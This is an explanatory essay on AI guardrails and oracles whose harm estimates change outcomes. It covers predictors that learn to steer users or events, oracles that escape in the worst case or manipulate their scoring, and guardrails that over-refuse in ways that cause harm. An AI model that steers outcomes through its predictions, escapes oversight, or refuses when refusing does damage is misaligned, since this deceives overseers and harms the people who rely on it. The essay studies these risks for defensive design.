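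The behavior also appeared without selection among a population of learners. In a second test, learners played a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move, so cooperating lowered the immediate reward but raised the next one. The researchers set Q-learning, a standard algorithm, to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so it often cooperated in the same round that it received the reward for having cooperated before.

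The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both users' interests and which users kept using the service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made it change users faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained this way changed users more. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's steering benefited a different learner, largely solved the problem in the first two tests but did not work well in the recommender.

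The same selection could happen by accident in a company. Suppose developers run two versions of the chemical plant's guardrail for a month each, one that reports 0.06 and approves and one that reports 0.97 and refuses. If they keep the version with the lower log loss, they will keep the one that refuses, which leads to 970 spills per thousand requests, even though nobody trained either version to steer.

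In a later toy experiment, Hudson found that models trained to compete did not learn to steer, even where steering would have been rewarded. Competitive training also removed steering that a model had already learned, faster and more fully than just removing the incentive did. Developers who discover that an estimator steers may therefore need to do more than correct how it is scored. All these experiments used toy problems or simulated users. They show that selection can produce steering, but they don't measure how often it would in a guardrail with real users.

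### Training without a signal from consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the signal that would reward steering. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and it is trained towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and those records. No part of training, including the choice between saved versions of a model, may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects or wants to happen, when people use its answers. The paper calls such training "consequence-invariant" and the resulting predictor "disinterested", because it has no stake in the outcome.

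The predictor can still forecast the consequences of each verdict. It could estimate a 6% chance of a spill if the guardrail approves the valve request and 97% if it refuses, but its training would not reward it for bringing about either verdict. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, would choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit. An imperfectly trained predictor might still become dangerous by accident, and Bengio and colleagues address that possibility with a separate theorem about how rare such predictors are.

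They use symmetry to define what it means to have no preference between outcomes. Imagine rearranging the possible futures while leaving the past unchanged and preserving every prior probability. If x is the context of a question, y the event in question and σ the rearrangement, a consequence-invariant predictor Q satisfies:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The Bayesian posterior always passes, because the rearrangement changes neither the prior nor the data, which lie in the past. A predictor that gives the same answer to every question also passes, so passing does not guarantee accuracy. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to respect the symmetry, since a partly trained predictor will probably violate it through ordinary errors. They present the symmetry as a specification more than a practical test, because finding a violation requires finding a suitable rearrangement.

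They illustrate the idea with a random walk. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the predictor's published estimate, as long as the estimate is between 25% and 75%. Every estimate in that range is accurate, so accuracy does not determine which one to publish. A predictor could therefore steer the marker towards +5 without losing accuracy, by publishing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

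A predictor that respects the symmetry between left and right cannot pull the marker towards +5 from every position. If it publishes a 75% chance of moving right at +3, it must publish a 25% chance of moving right at −3. The marker would then tend to move left from −3, away from +5.

Bengio and colleagues admit two limits:

- The symmetry does not protect a target that stays in place when left and right are swapped. A predictor can steer the marker towards 0 by publishing 75% on the left and 25% on the right, which satisfies the rule.
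- Protection depends on how many rearrangements turn the target event into separate, equally likely alternatives that the predictor's query language can describe. They do not analyse how many there are in realistic cases.

The second limit matters for guardrails because harm and safety are rarely equally likely. If a spill is less likely than no spill, exchanging the two would change the probabilities, so the definition does not allow it. The underlying chance events can be rearranged in finer ways, but the results may be hard to describe in words. The example therefore gives little reason to think that symmetry alone would prevent an estimator from favouring spills. Preventing this depends mostly on the ban on rewarding consequences, and how that ban relates to the formal symmetry remains an open question.

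### Guardrails retrained on production outcomes

A guardrail trained once on past records can comply with the ban. If developers retrain it, compliance depends on how they use the outcomes they observe after deployment. Bengio and colleagues allow such outcomes only as ordinary records in a new, larger dataset for a later training run. The plant's developers could record each request, the verdict and whether a spill followed, then stop adding records and train a new estimator on the dataset.

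Updating the estimator after each outcome would break the rule, because consequences of its own verdicts would enter the same training run. Trying several versions on live requests and keeping the most accurate would also break it, and is how the plant ended up with the version that refuses. Developers may instead compare versions on fixed records or a fixed set of tests. The drawback is that they can't choose between versions by their accuracy in production, which is the most direct evidence of how a guardrail performs in use.

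Developers could add user reports of wrongly blocked requests, like those Anthropic collects, to a new dataset without breaking the rule. Keeping whichever version of the estimator received the fewest reports would break it, because that would favour versions that approve too much.

Training on fixed data does not remove the effects of earlier verdicts. If the old guardrail refused every valve request, an estimator that ignores the verdict would learn a harm estimate of 0.97, even if training never rewarded it for steering outcomes. The dataset must therefore record each verdict, and the developers must ask the estimator separately about harm after approval and harm after refusal.

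The rule is also harder to follow over several generations of models. Even if each training run uses only fixed data, the company might reuse the model designs and training settings that gave the best production accuracy last time. That would work like slow population-based training, with the company's engineers choosing which versions to keep.

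## Which situation should the harm probability describe?

Every harm estimate assumes something about the verdict, even if nobody states the assumption. For the exploit request, developers could ask how likely a break-in is if nobody learns the verdict, if the guardrail approves, or if it refuses. They could also ask how much an approval would add to the risk. Each of these questions has a correct answer, but the answers can lead to different verdicts.

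### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The design relies on the fact that an oracle cannot steer the world with an answer that nobody reads. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward by escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it.

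After the oracle answers, a random "erasure" happens with some small probability. If it does, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system records it, waits for the outcome and scores it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is:

R = I · S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F given an erasure. That value cannot depend on o, because nobody has read o, so the oracle has one best answer rather than several self-consistent ones to choose from. The oracle gains nothing by escaping, provided it cannot manipulate the automated scoring.

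### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If a prediction was public, investors and consumers reacted to it. The company then earned 70% of its undisturbed profit, x, plus 60% of the prediction, p:

profit = 0.7x + 0.6p

The network learned only from erased episodes, where its error fell to zero. Its public predictions were still wrong because it had learned to predict x, and publishing x produces a profit of 1.3x. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. If people ask about every company equally often, the formula implies an average squared error of about 19 on public predictions, however long the network trains.

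Setting the profit equal to the forecast p gives a self-consistent forecast of p = 1.75x, so a forecast of 10.5 for the same company leads to a profit of 10.5. The forecast of 6 is correct if nobody reads it, while the forecast of 10.5 is correct when its own effect on the profit is included. More training data would not show which one to publish.

For warnings, it is often more useful to predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A plant manager who asks which tank will overflow next month wants to know which one would overflow without the warning, so that it can be repaired. A self-consistent answer would have to name an overflow that the warning fails to prevent.

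### What would an erased verdict be?

If nobody reads a profit forecast, the companies can carry on as before. The effect of a guardrail's verdict is harder to remove, because the verdict also determines whether the user gets an answer. If developers hide the verdict on the exploit request, the system still has to either send the code or withhold it. Sending it without comment gives a risk close to h_A, and sending nothing gives a risk close to h_R. The only difference is that the user sees no approval to be reassured by or refusal to react to. "The risk if nobody sees the verdict" therefore has no definite value until the developers choose what happens by default.

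Scoring also requires someone to find out what happened after each erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. A guardrail that sends the code by default would have to let some dangerous requests through to learn from them, and it would learn slowly. If developers erased 1% of 100,000 verdicts and 2% of the erased requests ended in harm, they would have 20 cases of harm to learn from.

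A backup system can also distort the estimate. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle may then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Many guardrails have several layers. If a second filter catches whatever the first one misses, the risk with only the first verdict erased may be 5%, and the first filter will rate a dangerous request as fairly safe. The developers would have to ask for the probability of harm in a world without either filter.

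### Imagining that nobody reads the answer

Holtman's version of the oracle computes the best answer for an imagined world in which people always see a blank screen, and it never erases a real answer. This makes learning harder, because the real records contain no blank screens. Holtman suggests using occasions when people read the answer to a different question, because they learned as little from it about the present question as they would have from a blank screen.

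*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead states the assumption in the question. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and estimates probabilities but has no goals. Users could ask it how likely an event is, assuming that someone deletes the answer immediately or takes a mitigating action chosen in advance. The assumption can be false, but it must not contradict the AI's training data. If it does, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, so any number is a valid answer and the AI could pick one that influences the world.

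To manage this risk, the paper adds a second instance of the same AI, which assesses whether revealing the first instance's answer might cause harm but does not alter that answer. The first instance can ignore the effects of its answer only because the second has to predict them. Suppose the first gives a bank a 2% chance of failing this month if nobody reads the forecast. The second might estimate that publishing even this figure would alarm depositors and raise the chance to 15%, so the system would withhold the forecast.

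Hubinger and colleagues doubt that an assumption can stop a predictor from accounting for its own influence. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model told to assume they did may infer that something strange has happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. A better assumption is that people promised to look at the prediction only if a random number came up a certain way, and it didn't. This works only if the model believes the number was truly random. Even then, other AI systems may work out what the model would have answered, and people may read those systems' predictions instead.

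Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the imagined world probably has to contain no powerful AI. An estimate for such a world would suit some scientific questions but would be of little use to a guardrail, because the harm from the exploit request depends on what a refused user would get from other AI models and on which AI tools defenders use.

### Readers do see the answer

Heitzig (2026) makes a simpler objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. Someone who asks an oracle a question knows they will read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they then believe, the counterfactual answer, which assumes nobody reads it, describes the wrong world. Heitzig adds that this influence is not a fault to remove, because people consult oracles to be informed and therefore influenced.

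The objection is strongest when people treat the answer as a forecast of what will now happen. An investor who reads "6" and expects a profit of 6 will be wrong by 1.8. The objection is weaker for warnings, because the plant manager wants to know what would happen without the warning. A guardrail differs from both cases because it has to either approve or refuse. The user will experience one of those verdicts, so the risk in a world with no verdict doesn't establish which is safer. Heitzig's solution accounts for the reader's reaction and reports a set of probabilities instead of one, which raises a separate question of how to choose among estimates that would all come true.

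### Asking about a particular verdict

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues also keep the reader in the picture. They treat releasing an answer as an action and ask what would follow from it. An interventional query marks the action with do(), a notation from the study of causation. For a guardrail, the two queries are:

h_A = P(H | request, do(approve))

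h_R = P(H | request, do(refuse))

The notation means that the verdict changes but everything before it stays the same, including who is asking and why. The resulting probability can differ from how often harm followed past refusals, because an earlier guardrail may have refused the most dangerous users.

Suppose half the people who send the exploit request are criminals and half are engineers. For criminals, the risk of harm is 50% after an approval and 10% after a refusal. For engineers, it is 10% and 2%. An old guardrail could tell them apart, so it refused every criminal and approved every engineer. In its records, harm followed 10% of refusals and 10% of approvals, so refusing appears to make no difference. But approving everyone would lead to harm in 30% of cases and refusing everyone in 6%, and these are the answers to the interventional queries.

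Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to learn to answer such queries. They suggest generating training statements containing do() from sampled causal models, and also setting up toy situations in which predictions change outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. The predictor should learn that do(refuse) changes the probabilities of later events but not those of earlier ones. A refusal imposed in this way is therefore not evidence that the user is a criminal.

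Interventional queries do not require a self-consistent estimate, because each answer already includes the effects of its own verdict. Self-consistency matters only if the system has to publish a single number. The paper assigns that problem to the scaffold, so it does not affect what the predictor learns.

### How much does approval add?

The guardrail still needs a rule for turning the two probabilities into a verdict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses a fixed threshold. Bengio and colleagues later proposed comparing the risk if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds the answer. They make the comparison in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are:

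logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Their rule concerns the release of predictions. For a guardrail that approves or refuses requests, it becomes:

refuse if logit(h_A) − logit(h_R) ≥ α

The developers choose α and should do so cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. With α = 0.5, the guardrail refuses if approval would multiply the odds of harm by about 1.65 or more. For any positive α, only an increase in risk can trigger a refusal, so the guardrail treats a case where approval would lower the risk the same as one where approval would leave it unchanged.

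The table compares this rule with a fixed threshold of 0.10 on h_A.

| h_A | h_R | Log-odds difference | Fixed threshold | Log-odds rule, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.06 | 0.14 | −0.94 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | Refuse | Approve |

The threshold rule and the log-odds rule agree when the probability of harm is 0.20 after approval and 0.02 after refusal, where refusing prevents 180 cases of harm per thousand requests. They also agree when those probabilities are 0.06 and 0.14, but only because the threshold here applies to h_A, the probability after approval. A guardrail that applied the threshold to any self-consistent estimate could report 0.14 instead and refuse. The log-odds rule uses both probabilities, so in this case it always approves.

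The fixed threshold and the log-odds rule disagree when the risk is high whatever the guardrail does. Sometimes the log-odds rule is plainly better. Suppose the valve at the chemical plant is old, so the chance of a spill is 12% if the guardrail lets the agent close it and still 97% if it does not. A fixed threshold of 10% refuses, which leads to 850 more spills per thousand requests than approving would. The log-odds difference is about −5.5, so the log-odds rule approves.

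The rules can also disagree when the risk is low. If h_A = 0.03 and h_R = 0.002, the fixed threshold approves the request. The log-odds difference is about 2.7, so the log-odds rule refuses it, which prevents 28 cases of harm per thousand such requests.

### When refusing barely helps

The choice is harder when the probability of harm is 0.30 after a release and 0.28 after a refusal. Per thousand requests, refusing prevents 20 cases of harm and 280 happen anyway, so the guardrail has to turn away 50 people to prevent one case. At 0.20 and 0.02, it turns away fewer than six. If most of the 50 are engineers with work to do, refusing them all holds up a lot of work and prevents little harm. Bengio and colleagues' rule reflects this view, because it counts only the harm that a release adds, with no assumption about how much harm would happen without the release.

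One argument for refusing is that approval would still add 20 cases of harm per thousand requests. Log-odds can obscure this because, when harm is rare, they measure something close to the proportional increase. With α = 0.5, the rule tolerates about 12 extra cases per thousand when the risk after a refusal is 2%, but about 110 when it is 28%. It would refuse a request that raised the risk from 0.1% to 1%, adding 9 cases per thousand, yet approve the one that adds 20. Turning people away might be worse than allowing 20 more stolen passwords, but few developers would accept 20 more deaths because 280 others were likely anyway.

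Another argument is that the 0.28 may depend on what other companies do. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and h_R is high only because a user whom one company refuses can go to the other four. Each company calculates that its own refusal would barely reduce the risk, so all five approve. If all five refused, the risk might fall to 5%. The log-odds rule doesn't account for this, because it changes the verdict on one request and holds everything else fixed. A fixed threshold on h_A would make all five refuse.

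The estimate of h_R is also likely to be less reliable than the estimate of h_A, because it depends on what refused users do where the company can't see them. If h_R were really 0.10, the log-odds difference would be 1.35 and the rule would refuse. A threshold on h_A avoids this source of error because it does not use h_R.

Neither rule accounts for how bad the harm is or how much the blocked help is worth, which matter most here. Kim and Perdomo's separation of forecasts from decisions allows a developer to put values on both and compare 20 prevented cases with a thousand refusals. The case for refusing seems stronger when the harm is severe and other companies could also help to prevent it. When the harm is minor and there are many legitimate users, the log-odds rule gives the more sensible verdict.

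### Small increases and very rare harms

A guardrail that evaluates releases one at a time can approve many small increases in risk that together are large. Ten releases that each add 0.4 to the log-odds of the same harm would all pass with α = 0.5. If their effects add up, they multiply the odds by about 55 and raise a 2% risk to about 53%.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and set a separate limit for the whole deployment. The per-release rule doesn't guarantee that the system stays within that limit, so developers have to check or assume that it does. If the number of releases is limited, they could divide the total limit among the releases. For example, if ten releases share a total of 0.5 equally, each must stay below 0.05, and the guardrail would refuse the request at both 0.30 and 0.28.

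For very rare harms, the verdict can depend on the choice of ε, the smallest probability the paper's method allows. The log-odds of a zero probability are infinite, so the method raises any probability below ε to ε and limits probabilities near one in the same way. Suppose an approval raises the chance of a catastrophe from zero to one in a thousand. If ε is also one in a thousand, the difference in log-odds is zero and the guardrail approves. If ε is one in a million, the difference is about 6.9 and the guardrail refuses.

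### When withholding is dangerous

Bengio and colleagues state that their framework assumes withholding an answer is the conservative option and results in inaction. Where withholding carries its own risk, they say, the threshold needs a separate analysis. This caveat is needed even though the rule already compares the risk of answering with the risk of refusing, and approves when refusing is worse. The rule can do this only if the estimates are good enough, and the rest of the design favours refusal when they are not.

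In the sedative example, the risk of serious harm is 2% after an approval and 8% after a refusal. With accurate estimates, the log-odds difference is about −1.45 and the guardrail approves. If developers make the estimator cautious by using the most pessimistic plausible theory of what happens after an approval, its estimate of that risk rises to 15%. The difference becomes 0.71, the guardrail refuses, and 80 people per thousand come to serious harm instead of 20. Caution about h_A alone makes refusal more likely. If refusing is also dangerous, developers need to be equally cautious about h_R, which makes approval more likely.

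The limit on the whole deployment has the same bias. The paper measures a system's added risk against a system that withholds every answer, so a guardrail that refuses everything has zero added risk. This measure is a sensible safety standard only if doing nothing is safe. At the chemical plant, a guardrail that refuses everything would satisfy any limit while 970 of every thousand overfilling tanks spilled.

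For agents, the paper's remedy is to fall back on a conservative default action or policy when the proposed action looks riskier than that default. The choice of default can reverse the verdict. Closing the valve carries a 6% risk of a spill, while doing nothing carries a 97% risk, so the guardrail should approve closing the valve if the default is to do nothing. But suppose the plant can also shut off the pump that fills the tank, which leaves a 1% risk. If that is the default, closing the valve raises the log-odds of a spill by about 1.8, so the guardrail should refuse and shut off the pump.

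Refusals to people vary in the same way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that rejecting an output might mean using a simpler AI with narrower limits, and Anthropic's switch to a weaker model is a refusal of this kind. Someone who asks about a sedative and gets a pharmacist's phone number is less likely to stop taking it abruptly than someone who gets an error message. Each kind of refusal has its own h_R, so developers have to specify the kind of refusal before an estimator can predict its effect.

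## How should a system choose when several harm estimates would come true?

Suppose the harm from a request is h_A = 0.06 if the system answers and h_R = 0.14 if it refuses, and the system refuses when its estimate exceeds 0.10. Either value would come true if used as the estimate, because 0.06 leads the system to answer and 0.14 leads it to refuse. Choosing between the two estimates therefore determines whether the system answers and how much harm results.

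A system has to choose one estimate when a single number must represent the risk, either because the threshold rule takes one input or because the developer publishes a risk score.

If the predictor makes the choice, accuracy can favour whichever outcome is easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues add that this incentive remains even if the predictor can only approximate self-consistent answers. Two proposals take the choice away from the predictor. One is to have ordinary code choose by a written rule, and the other is to report a set of probabilities instead of one.

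### A written rule for choosing

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues state self-consistency as a constraint on any prediction the system releases:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Here x is the context, y is the event, and Q is the predictor's probability for y if the system releases the number q. For the request above, both 0.06 and 0.14 satisfy the constraint.

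The scaffold chooses between such candidates by audited criteria. Acceptable criteria include performance on the training objective, calibration on fixed data, results on fixed tests, how closely a candidate satisfies the constraint, and how much harm the predictor estimates would result from it. If the scaffold chose the candidate with the least expected harm, it would release 0.06, and the guardrail would approve.

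These criteria have no fixed order, so two audited scaffolds could choose differently. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least committal prediction about the future. Such a rule will reduce harm in some cases and increase it in others. If the least committal prediction is the one closest to 50%, the scaffold would release 0.14 and the guardrail would refuse, which leads to more harm. At the chemical plant, where 0.06 and 0.97 are both self-consistent, the same rule would pick 0.06 and prevent most of the spills.

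Preferring less harm also fails in some cases, because the scaffold can choose only among estimates that would come true. With the old valve, the chance of a spill is 12% after an approval and 97% after a refusal. An estimate of 0.12 is above the threshold, so reporting it leads to a refusal and makes it false. Only 0.97 would come true if reported, so the scaffold has no lower estimate to choose.

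If no estimate is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release one that roughly minimises the gap between the estimate and the probability of harm that results from it. This can favour the more dangerous verdict. Suppose the probability of harm is h_A = 0.12 after approval and h_R = 0.02 after refusal, and the estimator reports two decimal places. An estimate of 0.09 leads to approval and is wrong by 0.03, while an estimate of 0.10 leads to refusal and is wrong by 0.08. The scaffold therefore releases 0.09, the guardrail approves, and 120 requests per thousand end in harm instead of 20.

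Their log-odds rule would catch this, because the difference is 1.9, well above a limit of 0.5. The danger is in a simpler system that picks the estimate with the smallest mismatch and applies a threshold to it directly.

### Is preferring less harm a form of steering?

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, describes a trusted oracle whose stock market forecasts come true whether it predicts a rise or a fall, because people trade on them. For the oracle to pick the forecast that is better for humanity, as we would like, someone has to specify what is better. Developers hoped to avoid that problem by building an oracle instead of an agent.

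A scaffold that prefers less harm does steer the world, as the objection says. But guardrails are meant to influence outcomes, and refusing a dangerous request also influences them. The important questions are whether people can inspect the preference and how much it can affect. Bengio and colleagues put the preference in code outside the predictor, where an auditor can read the rule and check it against a log of the candidate estimates. The preference must also stay out of training, or the predictor could learn to supply candidates that the scaffold would select.

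The preference can have more effect when there are more candidates. A choice between approving and refusing leaves little room for it. An oracle that writes in free text has far more possible answers, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* warns that it may find a wording that makes its answer come true. Even an honest predictor causes trouble when a scaffold searches many candidates. Suppose a hundred possible answers each carry a 5% risk, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest estimate will be about 2.5% on average. A scaffold that always picks the answer with the lowest estimate will appear to halve the risk, but it is only selecting the largest underestimate, and the actual risk is still 5%.

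The definition of harm is another weak point. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that their harm event need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. A scaffold that minimises predicted harm relies on the definition more heavily. In the exploit example, H covers only break-ins within thirty days, so the scaffold will prefer a candidate that leads to a break-in on day 40 over one that leads to a less serious break-in on day 20.

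The written rule is easiest to defend when there are few candidates and the harm is easy to define, as is the case when choosing between two verdicts on one request but not when choosing among economic forecasts.

### Reporting a set

Heitzig objects to letting anyone choose among the estimates that would come true, because an oracle could learn to exploit whatever rule makes the choice. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities, called a credal set, and a fixed mathematical rule determines which set.

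The reaction function now has to cover sets. Let f(S) be the true probability of the event after people hear the set S. If S contains one number, f is the ordinary reaction function g. If S is empty, people hear no answer, and f(S) is the baseline probability.

It would be too easy to require only that the true probability fall inside the reported set. "Between 0% and 100%" always passes and is useless. Heitzig instead calls a set K strongly self-consistent if

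K = { f(S) : S ⊆ K }

The right-hand side collects the probabilities that would result from announcing each subset of K, including the empty set and K itself. For the equation to hold, no such announcement may produce a probability outside K, and every number in K must result from at least one of them. Because the empty set is among the announcements, the baseline is always in K.

A set like this always exists, even when no single estimate is self-consistent. For any set, we can list the probabilities that would result from announcing its parts. A larger set has all the parts of a smaller one, so enlarging the set never removes anything from the list. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, any procedure with this property leaves at least one set unchanged, and one of these unchanged sets lies inside all the others. Heitzig's oracle reports that smallest set. This holds however people react, and if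 they don't react at all, the set contains only the ordinary estimate.

To find the smallest set, the oracle starts with no answer and records the baseline. It then works out what would happen if it announced the baseline, adds the result to the set, and repeats this for every part of the growing set until nothing new appears. With a continuous range of probabilities, the search may never finish, but it approaches the right set if f is continuous and the oracle also includes limiting values.

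### The startup example

Heitzig illustrates this with a startup whose chance of success depends on what its founder hears. The single forecasts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are each self-consistent. The value 0.8 is a tipping point. If the oracle keeps updating its forecast to match the founder's reaction, a forecast slightly above 0.8 climbs to 0.9, and one slightly below falls to 0.1. Without any forecast, the chance of success is 0.4.

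The founder reacts to the middle of the reported range, but a wide range unsettles them and pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. Starting from the baseline, announcing 0.40 gives a chance of about 0.31. Announcing 0.31 then gives about 0.23, and announcing the range from 0.31 to 0.40 gives about 0.27. The smallest set eventually contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40.

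This set misses 0.8 and 0.9, although both forecasts would come true. The baseline is below the tipping point, so a search that starts there never reaches them. Heitzig's even-handed alternative starts from the baseline and all the self-consistent forecasts together, and reports the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90. If the founder hears that interval, the chance of success is about 0.41, which is inside the range but far from any of the three forecasts. Heitzig leaves open which set is better to report.

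The smallest set is much simpler under three conditions:

- The oracle may report only intervals.
- The reaction to a single forecast is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises.
- Announcing a range never produces an outcome beyond those that the individual numbers in the range would produce.

The interval then runs from the baseline to the value that repeated forecasting would reach if it started there. The founder's case doesn't meet the last condition, because wide ranges have an effect of their own. Without that effect, the smallest interval would run from 0.10 to 0.40.

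A guardrail with a threshold violates the continuity condition because its reaction function jumps. When refusal works, the function also falls as the estimate rises. The smallest set still exists, since Knaster and Tarski's theorem doesn't need continuity, but the simple formula no longer applies. Rounding the ends of each interval outwards to two decimal places leaves only finitely many intervals, so the search must stop, and the result is self-consistent up to the rounding.

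### A guardrail with three verdicts

Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use the upper end of the set to decide whether to deploy, abstain or defer. In one version, the guardrail approves if the whole interval is below the threshold and refuses if the whole interval is at or above it. Otherwise, it defers to a human reviewer. Let h_D be the probability of harm after a deferral.

The table compares this version with the written rule, which selects the estimate with the least predicted harm and, as a fallback, the one with the smallest mismatch. The threshold is 0.10. The guardrail refuses if it has no estimate, so the baseline is h_R. The numbers in brackets are cases of harm per thousand requests.

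| Request | h_A | h_R | h_D | Written rule | Smallest interval | Even-handed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal backfires | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 | Approve (60) | 0.14 only: refuse (140) | 0.06 to 0.14: defer (80) |
| Refusal works | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Refuse (20) | 0.02 to 0.20: defer (50) | 0.02 to 0.20: defer (50) |
| Valve | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.97 | Approve (60) | 0.97 only: refuse (970) | 0.06 to 0.97: defer (970) |

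When refusal works, an interval can be a true report, but no single number can. If the system reports a risk of 2% to 20%, it defers, and the risk becomes 5%, which is within the interval. The written rule's report of 10% is false, but it leads to a refusal, which prevents 30 more cases of harm per thousand than deferral does. The interval is therefore the more honest report for someone reading a published risk score, though the false number works better here for someone who wants the least harm.

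When refusal backfires, the smallest interval depends entirely on what the guardrail does without an estimate. The search starts and stays at 0.14 if the guardrail refuses by default, and at 0.06 if it approves. Heitzig's rule is meant to leave no discretion, but developers choose the default that serves as the baseline. That default, rather than the estimate, then determines whether there are 60 or 140 cases of harm, and it may get less scrutiny than a written rule about harm.

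With the even-handed interval, the system avoids this dependence by deferring to a reviewer, which helps only if deferring is safe. At the chemical plant, the tank overflows before a reviewer can respond, so deferring is as bad as refusing.

### Would wide sets make the guardrail refuse everything?

With accurate reaction estimates, the guardrail defers only when its verdict can move the risk across the threshold, so allowing intervals as wide as 0.10 to 0.90 doesn't make it refuse every time. If h_A = 0.03 and h_R = 0.02, the smallest interval is 0.02 to 0.03 and the guardrail approves. If h_A = 0.30 and h_R = 0.15, the set contains only 0.15 and the guardrail refuses. The smallest set never covers the full range from 0% to 100% if any narrower one is strongly self-consistent, so its width reflects how people react.

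This version sends every request where refusal works to a reviewer, and these are the requests that guardrails exist to handle. A company without enough reviewers might refuse whenever an interval straddles the threshold. That is sensible when refusal works, but with the even-handed interval it also refuses the request whose probability of harm is 0.06 if approved and 0.14 if refused. Harm then follows 14% of the time, which is inside the reported range, so the record doesn't show that approving would have been safer.

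### Reactions to reports that nobody made

Both proposals depend on knowing how people would react to reports the system never issues. The scaffold can't compare 0.06 with 0.14 without predicting the effect of each, but only the report it releases has an observable outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training the estimator on questions of the form "what would the probability be if you answered q?", for many values of q, but they also call answering such questions accurately an open problem.

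An oracle that can report sets of values has to predict the reactions to many more possible reports. Ten possible values have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Allowing only intervals with two-decimal endpoints between 0 and 1 reduces the number to 5,151. If reporting a range never produces an outcome beyond those its individual numbers would produce, the oracle needs only the reactions to the 101 single values. A guardrail needs only h_A, h_R and h_D if users see the verdict but not the number.

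One wrong reaction estimate can leave the system with only one candidate to choose from. Suppose the true values are still 0.06 and 0.14, but the estimator puts h_A at 0.15. That estimate would lead to a refusal, so it isn't self-consistent, and the scaffold finds only 0.14 as a candidate. With refusal as the default, both of Heitzig's sets also contain only 0.14. The guardrail refuses, 14% of the requests end in harm, and the forecast looks perfect. Neither proposal would reveal that approval is safer, because the error is in the estimate for approvals, which never happen.

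## Do people take more risks after an approval?

The probability of harm after an approval, h_A, depends partly on what the user does next. If approvals make people bolder or less careful, an estimator that ignores this will underestimate h_A.

Suppose a guardrail approves the security engineer's request for exploit code. The engineer may feel protected and take more risk, which is called risk compensation. For example, they may run the code on a live server instead of a test copy, or ask for several more exploits. They may also run the code without reading it because they assume the system has already checked it, which psychologists call automation bias. They may also feel less responsible for the result because the AI company seems to have allowed the test, and so not ask the server's owner for permission.

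These reactions can occur separately. An engineer who doesn't read the code may still run it only on a test copy. Researchers also use different methods to measure them. For risk compensation, they check whether people make more attempts or bolder ones. For automation bias, they plant errors and see whether people catch them. For sense of responsibility, they ask people how responsible they feel.

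### What a missing warning implies

A guardrail often approves a request without showing a verdict, but a user who knows that the system refuses some requests can still infer something from getting an answer. Suppose someone asks for help with a home wiring plan and thinks there is a 10% chance that the plan is dangerous. They believe that the guardrail stops 80% of dangerous plans and never stops a safe one. After getting an answer, they should lower their estimate to about 2%. This reasoning is sound if their belief about the guardrail is true, but if the guardrail screens only for weapons and hacking, the risk is still 10%.

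Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied the same inference with news headlines. Fact-checkers can label only some false headlines, and a reader may assume that a headline without a label has passed a check. The researchers showed with a formal model that even a perfectly rational reader will trust unlabelled headlines more, whatever the reader's prior beliefs.

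In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. For one group, half the false headlines were tagged as disputed by fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, while the average for untagged false headlines rose to 0.229. Of those in this group who were asked about the untagged headlines, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified them.

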